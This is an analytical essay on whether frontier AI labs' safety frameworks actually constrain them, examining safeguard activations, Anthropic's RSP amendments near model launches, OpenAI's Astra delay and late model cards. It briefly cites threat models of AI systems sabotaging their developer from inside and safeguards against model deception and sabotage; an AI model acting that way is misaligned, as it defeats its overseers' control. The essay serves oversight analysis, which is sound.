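| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction | More evaluation needed on the critical level | Filters, monitoring, account enforcement | Responsibility and Safety Council | None disclosed |

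### Why ready safeguards prove little

OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent doesn't show that the company's leaders would have taken the same precaution if it had hurt the company. NTI's *Risky Business*, an analysis from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists the classification among its best practices and treats it as a demonstration of precaution, which may be a fair description of what OpenAI did.

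Applying a safeguard under uncertainty is consistent with a binding rule, but also with two other explanations. The leaders may have wanted the safeguard anyway. Anthropic's model weights are among its most valuable assets, so it would want to protect them from theft even without a framework, and no AI company wants a customer to build a biological weapon with its product. Or the leaders may have cared only mildly, but had the safeguard ready and saw little reason to leave it off.

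Suppose that after a worrying but inconclusive finding, a lab with a binding rule applies the safeguard 95% of the time. A lab without such a rule applies it 80% of the time if the safeguard is ready, but only 10% of the time if waiting for it would delay the launch by a month. Seeing a lab switch on a ready safeguard favours the binding rule by a factor of about 1.2, or less than one decibel. Seeing a lab wait a month for a safeguard favours it by a factor of 9.5, or nearly ten decibels. These numbers are invented, but at any lab whose leaders dislike delay, waiting for a safeguard will be stronger evidence of a binding rule than switching on a ready one.

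The safeguards were costly, and the labs had spent months or years building them before any finding obliged them to. This early spending shows that the leaders took the risk seriously. It is weaker evidence that the framework constrained them, because they weren't yet required to spend the money and could choose the pace.

The three decisions also aren't independent tests. They came within about ten weeks of one another, and each company described its step as precautionary. Once Anthropic had applied ASL-3, a rival that released a comparable model without extra protection would have looked reckless, and OpenAI and Google may have been responding partly to that.

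An on-time launch isn't evidence that a rule isn't binding, either. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures if the full safeguards weren't ready, provided these gave the same level of assurance. For example, the company could send questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model. Anthropic expected to rarely need anything stricter, such as withdrawing a model.

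Another difficulty is that the people a safeguard would burden may influence the finding that triggers it. At Anthropic, the two people who decided whether a model was safely below a threshold also decided on its release. If the safeguards weren't ready, these two people might be more easily persuaded that the model didn't need them. An outsider would then see the company follow its rule every time, because findings that required unready safeguards would never appear. The most useful case would therefore be a lab reporting that a model may have crossed a threshold, admitting that its safeguards aren't ready, and holding back the release until they are.

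### The delay of Astra

OpenAI came close to providing such a case in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyberattack ability in its model Astra. It later wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

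The safeguards also had visible drawbacks for customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, OpenAI gave full access to Astra's cyber abilities only to a small group of testers that included the US government. This was a bigger sacrifice than Anthropic's classifiers had required in 2025, so the idea that OpenAI used safeguards because they were ready-made and required little sacrifice is a poor explanation for what it did.

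It is harder to say how much of the delay the safeguards caused. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't measure the delay against one. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks because everything was paused". If that refers to the training pauses after the Hugging Face break-in, Astra might have been delayed even if its safeguards had been finished.

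The case also leaves open whether OpenAI's leaders chose to pause or had to. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Outsiders can't easily tell which was true for Astra. In the same article, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested another motive. He thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, researchers who could resign had some effective authority over Astra's release, and the written rule may have mattered less than it seems.

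There is some evidence that the rule mattered. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, and its leaders could have tried to relax the critical threshold before applying it to Astra. They applied the old threshold first, despite some drawbacks. But they may have done so because they agreed with it, or because changing it during a scandal would have looked terrible.

Anthropic has also slowed down over safety concerns, most recently in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model. An earlier case is better evidence of its leaders' preferences. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release publicly because of its cyberattack abilities. Instead, it gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences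 first. Anthropic's 2025 policy had set no threshold for cyberattacks and promised only to keep assessing the risk, so under that policy such a restriction would have been the leaders' own choice. If they were willing to withhold their most capable model without a clear rule requiring it, they would quite likely have put classifiers on Opus 4 without one too.

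## What does it mean when a safety framework is amended just before a release?

A lab whose safeguards fall short of its own framework can postpone the launch, add temporary protections or change the framework. Changing the framework is usually easiest, so critics are suspicious when a lab does it shortly before releasing a model. Anthropic gave them some reason for suspicion in May 2025. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 14 May, and its only substantive change made ASL-3 easier to meet. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

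### Version 2.2 and Anthropic's own staff

ASL-3 includes a security standard against theft of a model's weights. Both versions of the policy list "internal employees" among the attackers this standard must withstand, but the footnote to those words changed. Version 2.1 committed Anthropic to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to mitigating only "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

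Anthropic defined basic and sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access. A junior engineer who knows nothing about hacking is therefore a sophisticated insider if they can request temporary access.

Anthropic didn't disclose how many employees this excludes. When it published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, it intended to replace permanent high-level access to the weights with temporary access, which staff would request and a colleague would approve (Anthropic, 2026). That is sensible security, but it wouldn't shrink the excluded group, because people who can request temporary access also count as sophisticated insiders.

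On its website, Anthropic called the revision minor. It gave a reason for the change for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 security addresses. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the relatively few employees who could steal the weights added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which requires no theft.

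Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suspected that the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. Hackers often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so he doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised criminals, as ASL-3 still required, without being protected against its own engineers. He also disputed both reasons. He argued that thieves might steal a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to people who want weapons. He added that a less careful developer would have good reason to steal a model that can do a junior researcher's job.

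Greenblatt also argued that Anthropic might have broken its policy before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company found that it couldn't rule out that a model needed it. Anthropic presumably reached that finding about Opus 4 some time before the launch. It would have had little reason to change the standard if its security had met it by then, so it may have kept the model for days or weeks under weaker security than its policy required.

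He listed some ways in which Anthropic could have complied all the same:

- It may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up, and deleted any copies of the weights stored elsewhere.
- A late security assessment may have found a weakness, which Anthropic covered with temporary measures until the amendment took effect.
- It may have made the formal finding after 14 May, so that the old standard never applied to Opus 4. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, since delaying tests until a policy change lowers the bar would be especially bad.

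He didn't think the lower standard made Opus 4 very dangerous. He objected mainly to having to take Anthropic's compliance on trust.

Greenblatt's argument is weakest where it assumes that a company with adequate security would have left the footnote alone. Before its first ASL-3 launch, Anthropic had to write a report arguing, criterion by criterion, that it met the standard. Staff writing such a report are likely to notice old wording that commits the company to more than anyone intended, and "most insider risk" is hard to prove. They might then correct the wording even if the company could have met the original commitment. Narrowing the footnote about a week before the launch is therefore consistent with either an honest correction or an escape from an inconvenient rule.

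A few dates would help settle the matter more than further argument about the footnote. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve any interim measures and share the plan for them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If either of Greenblatt's first two explanations is right, there should be a plan from before 14 May. The date of the formal finding on Opus 4 would confirm or rule out the third.

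### The promise to define ASL-4

Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that the first RSP, from September 2023, had included a commitment "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic reached ASL-3 with Opus 4, and in Lovely's view it hadn't kept that commitment.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels work. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise was more specific. It also required Anthropic to define "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, before training an ASL-3 model.

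Each side is partly right. Version 2.2 contains a threshold for substantially helping a state's weapons programme, and Anthropic expected that a model at this threshold would need ASL-4 safeguards. But it hadn't yet specified those safeguards and planned to do so in a future update. The changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, records that the company had "decided not to maintain" the commitment on tests because thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

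Anthropic broke no rule that was in force in May 2025, since it had removed this one 52 days before the launch. The changelog is explicit about the removal, but the summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's website mentions only the new promise and not the one it replaced. Someone who read only the summary would think the policy had become stricter.

Lovely also asked what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time" and cited its amendment procedure, which requires board approval. This is a fair but partial answer, because the procedure restrains the company only if board members are willing to reject a change.

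### OpenAI's new framework and o3

OpenAI left an even shorter gap. It published its revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released o3, then its most capable reasoning model, the next day. Under the revision, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

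The clause doesn't seem to have helped OpenAI release o3, even though the timing looks bad. The company rated the model below High, so o3 didn't need the safeguards that the clause might have relaxed. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks is a better reason for suspicion. Under the old version, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High for persuasion after safeguards, so the removal would have mattered only if o3 came close to that score. OpenAI may also have timed the launch to fit the new framework. Rewriting a whole framework presumably takes months, while a company can easily move a launch by a day or two, and OpenAI may have wanted its new model to come out under its new rules.

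Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, which is two weeks older than the clause, has a footnote with much the same effect. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. In version 2.2, which keeps the footnote, the company also promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and make a case to the US government for regulation.

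Neither clause gives leaders a new power, because they could already amend the framework. The clauses add a list of conditions, which leaders can avoid by making an ordinary amendment. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy so that most of its plans no longer depended on reaching an acceptable level of risk regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

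### How often the dates would match by chance

Labs release models so often that many amendments will fall shortly before a launch by accident. Suppose a lab releases a model every 60 days and amends its framework on a random date. The 14 days before each release make up 14/60 of the calendar, so the amendment has about a 23% chance of falling in one of these periods. Now suppose the lab makes eight amendments, as Anthropic has since version 1.0. The probability that at least one falls within 14 days before a release is:

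1 − (1 − 14/60)⁸ ≈ 0.88

A critic who looks through eight amendments for a suspicious date will find one 88% of the time, even at a lab that never considers its launch schedule when it amends its policy.

The table replaces the assumed 60 days with real dates. The versions and their effects come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from the policy texts. The final release date is the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

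| Version | In force | Next Claude release | Days between | Effect on the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | Claude 2.1, 21 Nov 2023 | 63 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 Oct 2024 | 7 | Mixed: less frequent testing, new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 | Mixed: new thresholds, but no more promise to define the next level's tests |
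| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 | Looser: ASL-3 covers fewer insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 Apr 2026 | 42 | Mostly looser: fewer firm promises to delay, but regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 Apr 2026 | 5 | Clarified: meaning of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 29 | Tighter: more powers for the Trust |
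| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 2 | Mixed: new definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 24 Jul 2026 | 16 | Mixed: narrower AI research threshold, more disclosure of redactions |

Four of the eight amendments (2.0, 2.2, 3.1 and 3.3) came 14 days or less before a release. Counting Mythos Preview as a release is debatable because only selected organisations could use it. Excluding it would still leave four, because version 3.1 came exactly 14 days before Claude Opus 4.7.

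Four of the eight amendments came in the 14 days before a Claude release. From version 1.0 to Opus 5, Anthropic released Claude models on 19 different dates over 1,039 days, or about one every 55 days. The 14-day periods before those dates overlap a little and cover 252 days, about 24% of the total. If the amendments were timed at random, we'd expect about two of the eight to fall in those periods, and four or more would do so only about 10% of the time.

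But the average is misleading, because Anthropic released models much more often in 2026, when it also made five of the eight amendments. The 14-day periods cover 18% of the calendar before 2026 and 50% from January 2026 to the release of Opus 5. At these rates, we'd expect three matches by chance, with about a 36% probability of four or more and a 98% probability of at least one.

The count therefore gives no good reason to think that Anthropic times its amendments to its launches. The amendments before 2026 look slightly more suspicious, since two of the three match a launch, and chance would produce at least that many matches only about 8% of the time. But three is a tiny sample, and anyone who chooses a subset after seeing the table can find one that looks odd.

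An excess of matches could also have an innocent cause. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to add any further thresholds it needed whenever it upgraded a model's safeguards, so a launch under stronger safeguards was supposed to lead to an amendment. Preparing a launch also makes staff read the policy closely, and they may notice parts that need changing.

### What the amendments changed

The content of an amendment is better evidence than its date. An amendment suggests evasion if it relaxes a requirement that would have applied to the next model and that the company would have struggled to meet. Suppose 60% of pre-launch amendments are like this at a lab that rewrites inconvenient rules, and 20% are at a lab that is only tidying up, because staff notice careless promises just before a launch. Finding such an amendment then triples the odds that the lab is the first kind, which is about five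 decibels of evidence. The 60% and 20% are invented, but a match between dates that is 98% likely at an innocent lab can raise those odds by a factor of only about 1.02 at most.

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it disclosed that it had failed to meet the old rules in two ways. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit, which the new version extended to six months. It had also failed to design its tests in one area to show the safety margin that the old policy called for, and the new version dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet estimate such margins with confidence.

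So Anthropic has at least once fallen short of a rule and then relaxed it, which makes Greenblatt's suspicion about version 2.2 more plausible. But Anthropic volunteered that its tests were three days late, so we might expect it to disclose a security lapse too, and it announced none in May 2025. This is only weak evidence that there was no lapse, because disclosing a gap in the protection of a new model's weights would be much more embarrassing than disclosing late tests, and might help thieves.

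Version 3.1 was officially a clarification. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, and readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic answered that it meant the rate of progress. That threshold is harder to reach because, as the company notes, doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double output. If Mythos Preview had doubled productivity at Anthropic without doubling progress, the old wording might have applied to it and the new wording would not, so a change presented as a clarification can loosen a rule.

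Version 3.3 is hard to classify because it moved two parts of one threshold in opposite directions. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the new definition, the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists through the whole process of designing and deploying the weapon, which makes it harder. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind.

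This amendment came two days before Opus 4.8 and two weeks before the more capable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose *System Card* is dated 9 June. Its timing is as awkward as that of version 2.2. The stakes were lower, however, because for models at this threshold the company planned mainly to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers.

Of the four matches, version 2.2 remains the most suspicious. It loosened a requirement, and Opus 4 was the first model the requirement would have applied to. The only part of the test still unresolved is the last one, whether Anthropic would have struggled to meet the old standard.

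Looking only at amendments close to a launch also misses some important ones. Anthropic dropped its promise on ASL-4 tests seven weeks before Opus 4, and version 3.0 of its policy, the version that weakened it most, came six weeks before the next release. A lab that expects a rule to cause trouble can change it early, when fewer people are watching. A change made when a model is nearly ready may reflect poor planning as much as bad faith.

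Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic doesn't rewrite every rule that is about to apply. In July 2026, version 3.4 narrowed the threshold for automated AI research again, so that a model doesn't reach it if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed down. In November, Anthropic still announced that it had met the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times story, reported that the company had activated part of its policy just before going public. Its leaders could have proposed a version 3.5 to avoid that announcement. That they made it then is better evidence of restraint than the July wording is of evasion, although a company selling shares also has legal reasons to be careful about what it conceals.

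### Who can change the rules

Under every version of the RSP since at least 2.1, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure in 2025, the officer co-proposed version 2.2, so the chief executive didn't use the amendment to get around an officer who was openly refusing. The officer may still have given way in private.

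If the directors had rejected version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, rely on temporary measures or delay the launch. Their approval doesn't show whether they would have refused a change they disliked, or whether they knew how soon the launch was. At OpenAI, leadership can relax a rule without asking the board.

Some amendments change who decides, so a map of who holds authority can be outdated as soon as one takes effect. Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board approved the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Version 2.0 ended this because the tests changed too often, and it gave the Responsible Scaling Officer more duties. Version 3.4 requires at least 200 people to see complete Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but the change also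 means fewer employees can notice if a published report leaves out something important.

Anthropic can now change some of its safety plans without amending the RSP. Since version 3.0, it has kept many specific goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy requires the company to share the Roadmap with the board and the Trust, but does not name anyone who must approve changes to it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives old goals, including one on finding jailbreaks that the company completed in October 2026, nearly three months early. That change was harmless, but an outsider who counts only versions of the RSP would also miss harmful changes to the Roadmap.

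Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, is the only amendment that clearly tightened the policy without loosening anything else. It gave the Trust the right to receive regular briefings, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust before choosing them. These powers keep the Trust better informed, which matters because version 3.0 had just removed the company's duty to inform it before going ahead with a model. A review may still come too late to affect a decision, since a reviewer has 30 days to comment on a report that the chief executive and the officer may already have approved.

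The Trust also holds these powers under a document that others can amend. The chief executive and the officer could propose removing those powers, and the board could agree after consulting the Trust, even if the Trust objected. The Trust's best protection is its right to choose directors, which doesn't come from the RSP, but that right was slow to take effect. Lovely cites a TIME report that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors.

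## What do late model cards show?

A lab can follow every rule in its safety framework and still launch a model before outsiders can check anything. Outsiders rely on model cards for test results, and in 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each launched a prominent product without one. Critics took the missing cards as signs that the labs hadn't finished testing or that their safety staff couldn't stop a launch. A late card is weak evidence for either explanation, though either may be true.

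### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), described the model as the company's most intelligent and as "experimental". On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental. According to TIME's later summary of her account, Google releases experimental versions in a limited way, collects feedback, and, when the production version launches, publishes the results of tests it has already run.

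On 16 April, 22 days after the launch, Google published a card with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it added 17 pages about specific evaluations, and a longer report followed in late June.

Critics pointed to Google's promises. At the White House in July 2023, the company had pledged to publish reports on its major new models, including their safety evaluations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and explain how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, thought the late, thin card suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the launch. But he also said Google might have finished the tests and adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released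 safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

Most people who hear a company promise a safety report on a new model will expect to read it by the time they start using the model. Google could argue that it technically broke no promise, because the ones Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, and there is a reasonable argument that same-day cards encourage staff to rush the tests. But if Google meant to publish its reports within a month or so of launch, it could have said that.

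In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, asks the company to define deployment so that it includes any publicly accessible model, give a timetable for future safety reports, and name outside testers along with the exact timing of their work. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025), Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting, that it was keeping its commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the launch.

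### Measuring the gap

The other cases from 2025 look similar at first. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025), but its *Deep research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February. In April the company said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. xAI announced Grok 4 on 9 July (xAI, *Grok 4*, 2025), and eight days later Nolan (2025) noted the missing card in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

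| Product | Launch | Card | Gap | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None planned | No card | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None in the card |

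These figures are uncertain. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has only a "last updated" date, and TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report. Either TIME missed a document that had been online for nine days, or xAI posted it after the listed date, in which case the gap was more than seven weeks.

Outsiders can also overestimate how late a model card was. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list on its website gives one date for each card, usually that of the latest update. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025. An outsider who took this for the date of first publication would calculate a gap of 94 days instead of 22.

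### What a late card is evidence for

A late card is good evidence that the lab didn't require publication before launch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab with this requirement publishes late 2% of the time by mistake, and a lab without it publishes late 40% of the time. A late card is then 20 times as likely from the second kind of lab, which is 13 decibels of evidence. We also learn a little about authority, because whoever approved the launch didn't need the card, and nobody who wanted it published first managed to delay the launch.

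It is harder to conclude from a late card that testing was unfinished. A lab can hardly publish a full card before it finishes testing, but even after that it may still be writing the card, waiting for its lawyers or saving the card for a wider release. Suppose a lab that doesn't require cards launches 15% of its models before finishing the tests, and its cards are late for 95% of those models and 30% of the others. This gives roughly the 40% above. A late card then raises the probability of unfinished testing from 15% to about 36%, so the lab had probably still finished testing.

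Deep Research may be an example. OpenAI rated it "medium" in all four areas of the old Preparedness Framework, which barred the release of anything rated higher. If the company followed that rule, it had those scores before the launch and published them 23 days later. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI ran these evaluations before giving the tool to its first users. This is OpenAI's own account, written afterwards, but many employees would have known if it was false.

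For Gemini 2.5 Pro, there is better evidence than the gap. The UK institute's tests hadn't begun when Google decided to launch, so they can't have influenced that decision. Google's statement of 2 April also covers less than it seems to. The spokesperson mentioned development evaluations and assurance evaluations, in which staff outside the model team check the model's behaviour. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes both, and treats the tests for severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, as an additional process. The statement could therefore be true even if the tests for severe dangers were still running on 25 March.

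Google may not have considered those tests necessary before the launch. It wrote in the card that it tests "at a regular cadence" and after exceptional jumps in ability, and that its Gemini 2.0 results had already made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. When it did test Gemini 2.5, the results reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google wrote that it was "putting in place" a response plan, so the plan was apparently unfinished when the card came out. Google quite plausibly learned of the alert after the launch, but the wording is also consistent with it knowing beforehand and taking weeks to write the plan. The lawmakers were right to ask for dated test results, which would settle this.

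A complete card can also mislead readers about launch day. In its card for Grok 4, xAI reported tests of the versions "now available" to customers and described the safeguards in place at the time of writing. Grok 4 answered 60–71% of questions on a test of practical virology, compared with 22% for human experts, so xAI added filters against biological weapons. xAI didn't say when it added them. If it did so in August, customers had a model with expert-level knowledge of biology and no such filters for up to six weeks.

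A gap between a launch and its model card is almost no evidence for critics' third conclusion, that safety staff couldn't block the launch. Safety staff with a veto might not use it over a document, and some would probably rather spend launch week testing than writing. If staff with a veto insisted on a same-day card for one launch in ten, a late card would be only about 1.1 times as likely at a lab where staff had no veto as at a lab where they had one.

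According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google's Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions, as it later did for Deep Think. If so, a safety body approved the launch without a card, and its approval is not evidence that it lacked the power to refuse. To show that the council lacked that power, an outsider would need a recorded objection, such as a message in which a member asks Google to wait for the missing results, and evidence that Google launched before anyone withdrew the objection.

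### Preview, experimental and other labels

If a company has to publish a card only at the production launch, whoever chooses the label also decides when the card is due. Days before Doshi explained that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, Google had made it available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME. The label reflected the model's place in Google's product schedule and had little to do with how many people could use it. This also weakens Bankston's more charitable explanation, because most users seem to have had access to the model well before the card appeared.

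Google wasn't consistent about the label either. It launched the model as "experimental" but was calling it a "preview" by mid-April. In May it released a newer preview and renamed the March version "Experimental (03-25)" throughout the card to tell them apart. For the newer version, Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and otherwise relied on the March results when judging severe risks.

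Some models never reach the stage when a card is due. Google DeepMind lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that it released the model only as an experimental version.

The same label could also postpone approval of a safety case, which is more important than a model card. Google DeepMind's framework required this approval for a dangerous model only before general release, so the company could put it off if opening a model to hundreds of millions of people doesn't count as a general release. This didn't matter for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google assessed as below every critical level, but it might for a more dangerous model. An authority map of Google should therefore include the people who decide what to call a release. They may well work in product management, where an outsider looking for safety bodies wouldn't think to look.

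OpenAI seems to have had a similar practice for Deep Research, though without the label. At first, only subscribers paying $200 a month could use the tool. Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, noted that OpenAI was extending it to $20 subscribers on the day the card appeared. The company may have regarded the wider release as the real launch, or it may have needed the three weeks after the first release to write the card.

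OpenAI avoided publishing a model card for GPT-4.1 by calling it "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a safety evaluation. A company that always has a stronger model on sale could use this argument for most of its releases.

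### Deadlines in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) removed much of this freedom when it took effect at the start of 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's aim as producing more evidence about AI risks while trusting companies to design their own safety practices. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

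Every developer of frontier models must now publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified one. According to DLA Piper (2025), the report must include the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, which National Law Review calls the law's most demanding. "Before, or concurrently with" deployment, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) allows them to do this in a model card.

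The law also makes labels less useful for avoiding its requirements. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can't exempt a model by pointing to a better one in its own range. It counts a model as deployed once third parties can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An "experimental" release to hundreds of millions of people would probably count as deployment, although Doshi's description of collecting feedback to improve the model sounds a little like the exception.

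These rules change what a late card shows. In 2025, a company that published late broke, at worst, a voluntary pledge with no deadline. If a large developer did so now, the people who set the launch date would have ignored the company's lawyers or failed to ask them. But a punctual card is now weaker evidence that safety staff have any influence, because the legal department has its own reasons to insist on publishing on time. The legal pressure is also modest, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which the stricter duties begin.

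The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks, separate from the model card, by the time they put the model on the European market. The public may get only a summary of this report, so a missed deadline could be clear evidence to the AI Office without anyone else being able to see it.

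### The cards of 2026

OpenAI released a safety report with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It later published system cards for GPT-5.6, the preview version of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, so at both companies the word "preview" no longer meant that a model had no card.

Google's and xAI's records are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind gives 19 February for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 October for Gemini 4 Argon, but these are the latest dates on which the cards could have first appeared. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, but as with Grok 4, customers may have first been able to read it on a different day.

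The main accusations in 2026 have concerned the cards' contents. In February the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by a model at that level, and the Midas Project saw no sign of them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model.

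OpenAI said that its tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such independence in GPT-5.3-Codex, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure independence. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

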